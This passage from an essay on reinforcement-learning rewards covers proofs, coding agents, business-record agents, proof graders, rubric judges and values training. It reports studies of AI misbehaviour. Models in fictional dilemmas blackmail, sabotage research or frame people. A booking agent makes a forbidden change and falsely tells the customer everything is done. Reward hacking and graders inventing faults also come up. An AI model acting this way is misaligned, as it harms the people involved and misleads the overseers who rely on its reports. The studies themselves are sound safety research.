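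| Style, judgement and values | Only with a stand-in for people's views | Often not | Usually | Often the reasons behind an answer |

### Proofs and definite answers

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. He found the proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers with the company's model, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and that Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Reading it at a thousand lines an hour would take more than eight working years. People still have to check the formal statement and look for added assumptions,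 but that takes far less work than reading the whole proof.

The certificate establishes that the theorem is true, but it would have been the same if Claude had trained on ten times as much human mathematics or a tenth as much. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is therefore very good evidence of what a proof checker can certify, but it is no evidence that the model needed little human teaching.

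A certificate also doesn't explain why a theorem is true, which is a large part of what mathematicians want from a proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines, posted five days after the first. A person could learn far more from the shorter version, but both pass the check, so training a model on that result alone would not favor the shorter one.

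Mathematics with definite answers satisfies the conditions almost as well, as R1-Zero's AIME results suggest, though lucky answers can pass.

### Programming

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that fixes bugs in real software projects, where tests are used to check whether each fix works. The starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solved 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which mainly taught it to follow the instructions and use the right format, raised this to 20%, and reinforcement learning with DAPO then raised it to 39%. The agent also solved 35% of a newer set of problems from May and 31% of another from June, which is reassuring because OpenAI later found faults in SWE-bench Verified.

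Longer tasks are harder to learn from because successes are rarer and each attempt takes more computation. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes training on 1,200 curated tasks with sessions of up to a million tokens. The run took 18 days on 144 processors, or about 62,000 processor-hours. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of long tasks that an agent does by typing commands, the model's success rate more than doubled, from 5.6% to 12.0%, but it still failed most attempts. If every training task had a pass rate of 5.6%, about 63% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so it is essential to choose tasks the model can sometimes do.

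### Updating records in a business

Much office work ends with a change to a database, so it is easier to check than it looks. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. Checking that field reveals the failure, which a grader who read only the agent's reply would miss.

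ThinkingBox is a simulated workplace for catching such failures. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same records. A second model plays the customer and gives details, such as the booking reference, only if the agent asks. At the end, a program compares the whole database with the correct final state. Some requirements don't affect the records, such as warning the traveller that a quiet room is subject to availability. For these, a judge model answers one narrow yes-or-no question about the reply.

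Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the reward as a product:

```
reward = c1 × c2 × ... × cm     (each check c is 1 if passed, 0 if failed)
```

If any check fails, the whole reward is zero, so an agent that changes the right booking but also refunds the wrong customer gets no reward.

The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO for 50 steps, then gave it 20 attempts at each of 507 test tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The results below come from the paper and from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

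| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attempts | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

Kundu and Milletari (2026), in *ThinkingBox*, illustrate the effect of training with a $1,450 hotel booking that company policy forbids changing without a manager's approval. Before training, the model changed it anyway in 15 of 20 attempts, issued a refund and told the traveller that everything was done. After training, it left the booking and payments alone every time, and in 19 attempts all the other records were also right.

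Training made the model more reliable, as in much of the work on pass@k. The number of tasks it could solve at least once fell slightly, possibly by chance. This may be the kind of improvement a business needs, but the trained model was still far from reliable. Its average was higher than GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%, yet Astra passed all 20 attempts on 231 tasks.

Results for a smaller model in the same study suggest that some initial success matters. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 19.9% to 41.9% on retail tasks after training, but only from 1.2% to 2.4% on bank support. Retail tasks may be easier to learn for other reasons too, but the contrast is consistent with a model needing successes to learn from. For the larger model, the researchers deliberately chose 187 training tasks that it had sometimes completed and sometimes failed.

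It is less clear how far the training carries over to other domains. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's announcement describes the benchmark as a test on domains different from those in training, while the notes published with the code describe it as new tasks in the same workflow domains and explicitly avoid claiming more. The training tasks are not public, so outsiders can't check which description is right. It is safer to conclude that the model learned to handle new tasks in the domains it was trained on.

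The benchmark also provides little evidence of how much office work a program can check, because its builders chose tasks that could be checked. Li and colleagues wrote the workflows, records, tools and checks, with company policies of up to 3,684 words. They then removed tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes that a program could not verify, although real office work includes such tasks.

### Training a grader for written proofs

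Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which a formal checker cannot read, and a proof often has no final answer to compare with a known one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek therefore trained a model to grade proofs, relying on experts mainly at the start of the grader's training.

Experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fundamental flaw. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train the grader to predict these scores:

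```
reward for the grader = 1 - | grader's score - expert's score |
```

A grader that gave 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 would receive a reward of 0.5. But a grader could receive full reward for giving a bad proof the right low score, even if it invented the faults. DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader, again starting from experts' assessments, to judge whether the faults the first one listed were real. With the second grader's judgments added to the reward, the average quality of the first grader's written analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

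The grader's scores became the reward for a model that writes proofs. The model also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was higher when the assessment was accurate, so pointing out a gap in the proof could bring a higher reward than leaving it unmentioned.

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples to learn from. DeepSeek replaced the experts by running many independent checks on each proof. If a grader notices a subtle fault 30% of the time, eight checks will find it at least once 94% of the time. But if the grader also raises a false alarm in 5% of checks, eight checks will produce at least one false alarm on 34% of sound proofs. To filter these out, DeepSeek counted a reported fault only when most of the second grader's assessments confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, automatic scores replaced expert ones entirely.

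The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. The method reduced human annotation for work that cannot be checked exactly. But it was used in mathematics, where people agree unusually strongly about what counts as a mistake, and the experts' early scores still determined what both graders checked for. More checks would not reveal a kind of error that both graders consistently miss.

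### Rubrics for medicine and professional work

Doctors and lawyers do not agree about good answers as closely as mathematicians agree about proofs, but they can often list what a good answer must contain. A rubric-based reward uses such a list:

1. A person or a model writes criteria for the task.
2. The model in training makes several attempts.
3. A judge model decides whether each attempt meets each criterion.
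4. A program combines the decisions into one score.
5. An algorithm such as GRPO makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable.

Thinking Machines documents a version for agents that work on files. The software compares the files before and after the attempt, and the judge checks the changes and the agent's final answer against each criterion. The score is the share of criteria passed.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a fever in a two-month-old baby. The answer might be graded on whether it advises urgent medical attention, warns against aspirin, asks about other symptoms and uses plain language. With equal weights, an answer that meets all but the first criterion would score 0.75, even though it omits the most important advice. If that criterion counts five times as much as each of the others, the score falls to 3/8, or 0.375. Someone has to use medical judgement to choose those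 weights.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of two kinds of judge, used to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with GRPO. One judge gave each answer an overall rating, and the other used a rubric for the question. The best rubric version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Models wrote the training rubrics, using reference answers as a guide. HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, so it may favour a model that has learned to cover every item on a list.

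OpenAI recruited 262 physicians to write HealthBench's rubrics, and they produced 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten for each. OpenAI also compared its judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians and found that the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. GPT-4.1 is therefore a reasonable substitute for one physician, with comparable error.

Even a small error rate matters when a rubric is long. A judge that is wrong on 5% of criteria, at random, will mark all the criteria in a 40-item rubric correctly only 13% of the time. If one answer truly meets 32 criteria and another meets 30, the judge will rank the worse answer first about 12% of the time and score them equal about as often. Training can average out these random mistakes over many attempts, but not a consistent one, such as always accepting a confident tone as evidence of accuracy.

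Judges' approvals can also be more reliable than their objections. Li and colleagues had two language models debate whether simulated customers had kept to the facts they were given, and people then reviewed 120 of the customers' messages. The reviewers mostly agreed with the models' approvals, but much less often with their objections. A reward with this bias would penalize many good attempts.

Results on professional work are so far encouraging but hard to interpret. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. The trained model outscored its starting model on all six benchmarks of such work, by an average of 4.1 points. On the company's own set of tasks, it also outscored Claude Fable 5, and it cost $0.13 per task compared with $8.19 for Claude Fable 5. The model may have an advantage on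 tasks designed by the company that trained it, and without a version trained some other way, one can't tell how much the reward contributed. Paper Instruments writes that a defensible reward for open-ended work "has to be shaped per task".

This is a problem for the fifth premise. If "a program can check it" includes a language model applying a list of criteria, most requests may well qualify, even many of the writing and brainstorming requests that dominated InstructGPT's log. But when people write the criteria, they are still teaching the model, in a new form, and when models write them, those criteria replace the professional's judgment of a good answer. If the phrase means an exact check, as in the original argument, the premise is false for most of that log.

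### Style, judgement and values

Lists of criteria help less when the quality people want is hard to break into parts. A joke can meet every item on a rubric and not be funny. To train R1 for helpfulness, DeepSeek had to use a reward model, and used it only in the last 400 steps for fear of reward hacking. The models could clearly write helpful answers already, but DeepSeek lacked a check that they could satisfy only by being helpful.

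Training values is also difficult because developers want good behaviour in situations nobody has thought to test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases.

The first remedy was close to rejection sampling. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, used a judge model to keep only those in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned on them. Although every example showed the right behaviour, the misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. They got much better results by adding instructions that led the assistant to explain its ethical reasoning, then removing those instructions before training.

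| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added training | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row's training data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, which is quite unlike the test. Training on this data achieved the same result with a twenty-eighth of the text, and did better on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test had mainly improved the test score, which is dangerous because it hides a problem without removing it.

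The quality of the advice accounted for most of the difference. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why). Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. A check on whether the assistant had misbehaved could not have produced this quality, because mediocre and wise answers would both pass.

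Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on text about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had earlier been trained on documents describing different principles. Examples of good behaviour fit more than one set of values, and the documents seem to influence which set a model infers.

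These experiments don't fully support either side of the argument about human data. Claude wrote nearly all the training text, so people supplied very few demonstrations. But most of the training was supervised fine-tuning, which the researchers chose because it was faster to experiment with (they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts). People also had a great deal of influence through a small amount of text, since the whole method depends on a document in which they set out what they want and why.

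### Effects on other abilities

Training a model on checkable tasks may also affect its performance on other tasks, and the evidence in earlier sections is mixed. Training on one mathematics problem improved results in other sciences, while *Tülu 3*'s safety score fell slightly after RLVR. DaisyRose, trained only on agent tasks, made small gains elsewhere. Its score for following unfamiliar constraints rose from 79.5% to 82.4%, and its score on GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions rose from 89.2% to 90.7%, a gain of three questions out of 198. DaisyRose's results show no sign of harm, but none of the tests covered writing or conversation.

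*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's ability to stay in character, which mathematics rewards do not measure. The researchers trained copies of one model on grade-school mathematics with matched budgets. They then measured consistency in role play and accuracy on MATH500, averaged over 16 assigned personas such as a scientist or a kindergartener.

| Training | MATH500 accuracy | Role-play consistency |
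| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.5 | 3.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on solutions | 34.6 | 2.53 |
| RLVR | 46.8 | 3.06 |
| RLVR with personas in the prompts | 47.1 | 3.41 |

RLVR made role play slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning worsened role play about five times as much and also hurt mathematics. This comparison suggests that imitating a fixed set of solutions threatens a model's other abilities more than RLVR does, although the paper emphasizes the harm from RLVR. The result is consistent with the finding that supervised fine-tuning changes far more of the weights.

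Oh and colleagues explain the loss by treating RLVR as a filter on style. In their simplified model, training multiplies the share of attempts in each style by

```
1 + (e^(1/β) - 1) · (success rate in that style)
```

and then rescales the shares to add up to one. Here β is the penalty weight, as before. Suppose a model writes half its solutions in a childlike voice, with a success rate of 20%, and half like a textbook, with a success rate of 80%. If e^(1/β) is 10, the multipliers are 2.8 and 8.2, and the childlike share falls from 50% to about 25%. Nobody penalized the childlike voice. It became rarer because it went with wrong answers.

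The remedy in the table's last row was to put a randomly chosen persona in each training prompt, so that the model learned to solve problems in many voices. This required no new reference answers and did not lower mathematics performance. Accuracy also came to depend less on the persona, with the worst persona's score rising from 69% to 84% of the best one's. A developer can use this kind of remedy only after noticing which ability is at risk, and the mathematics reward would not have revealed the risk.
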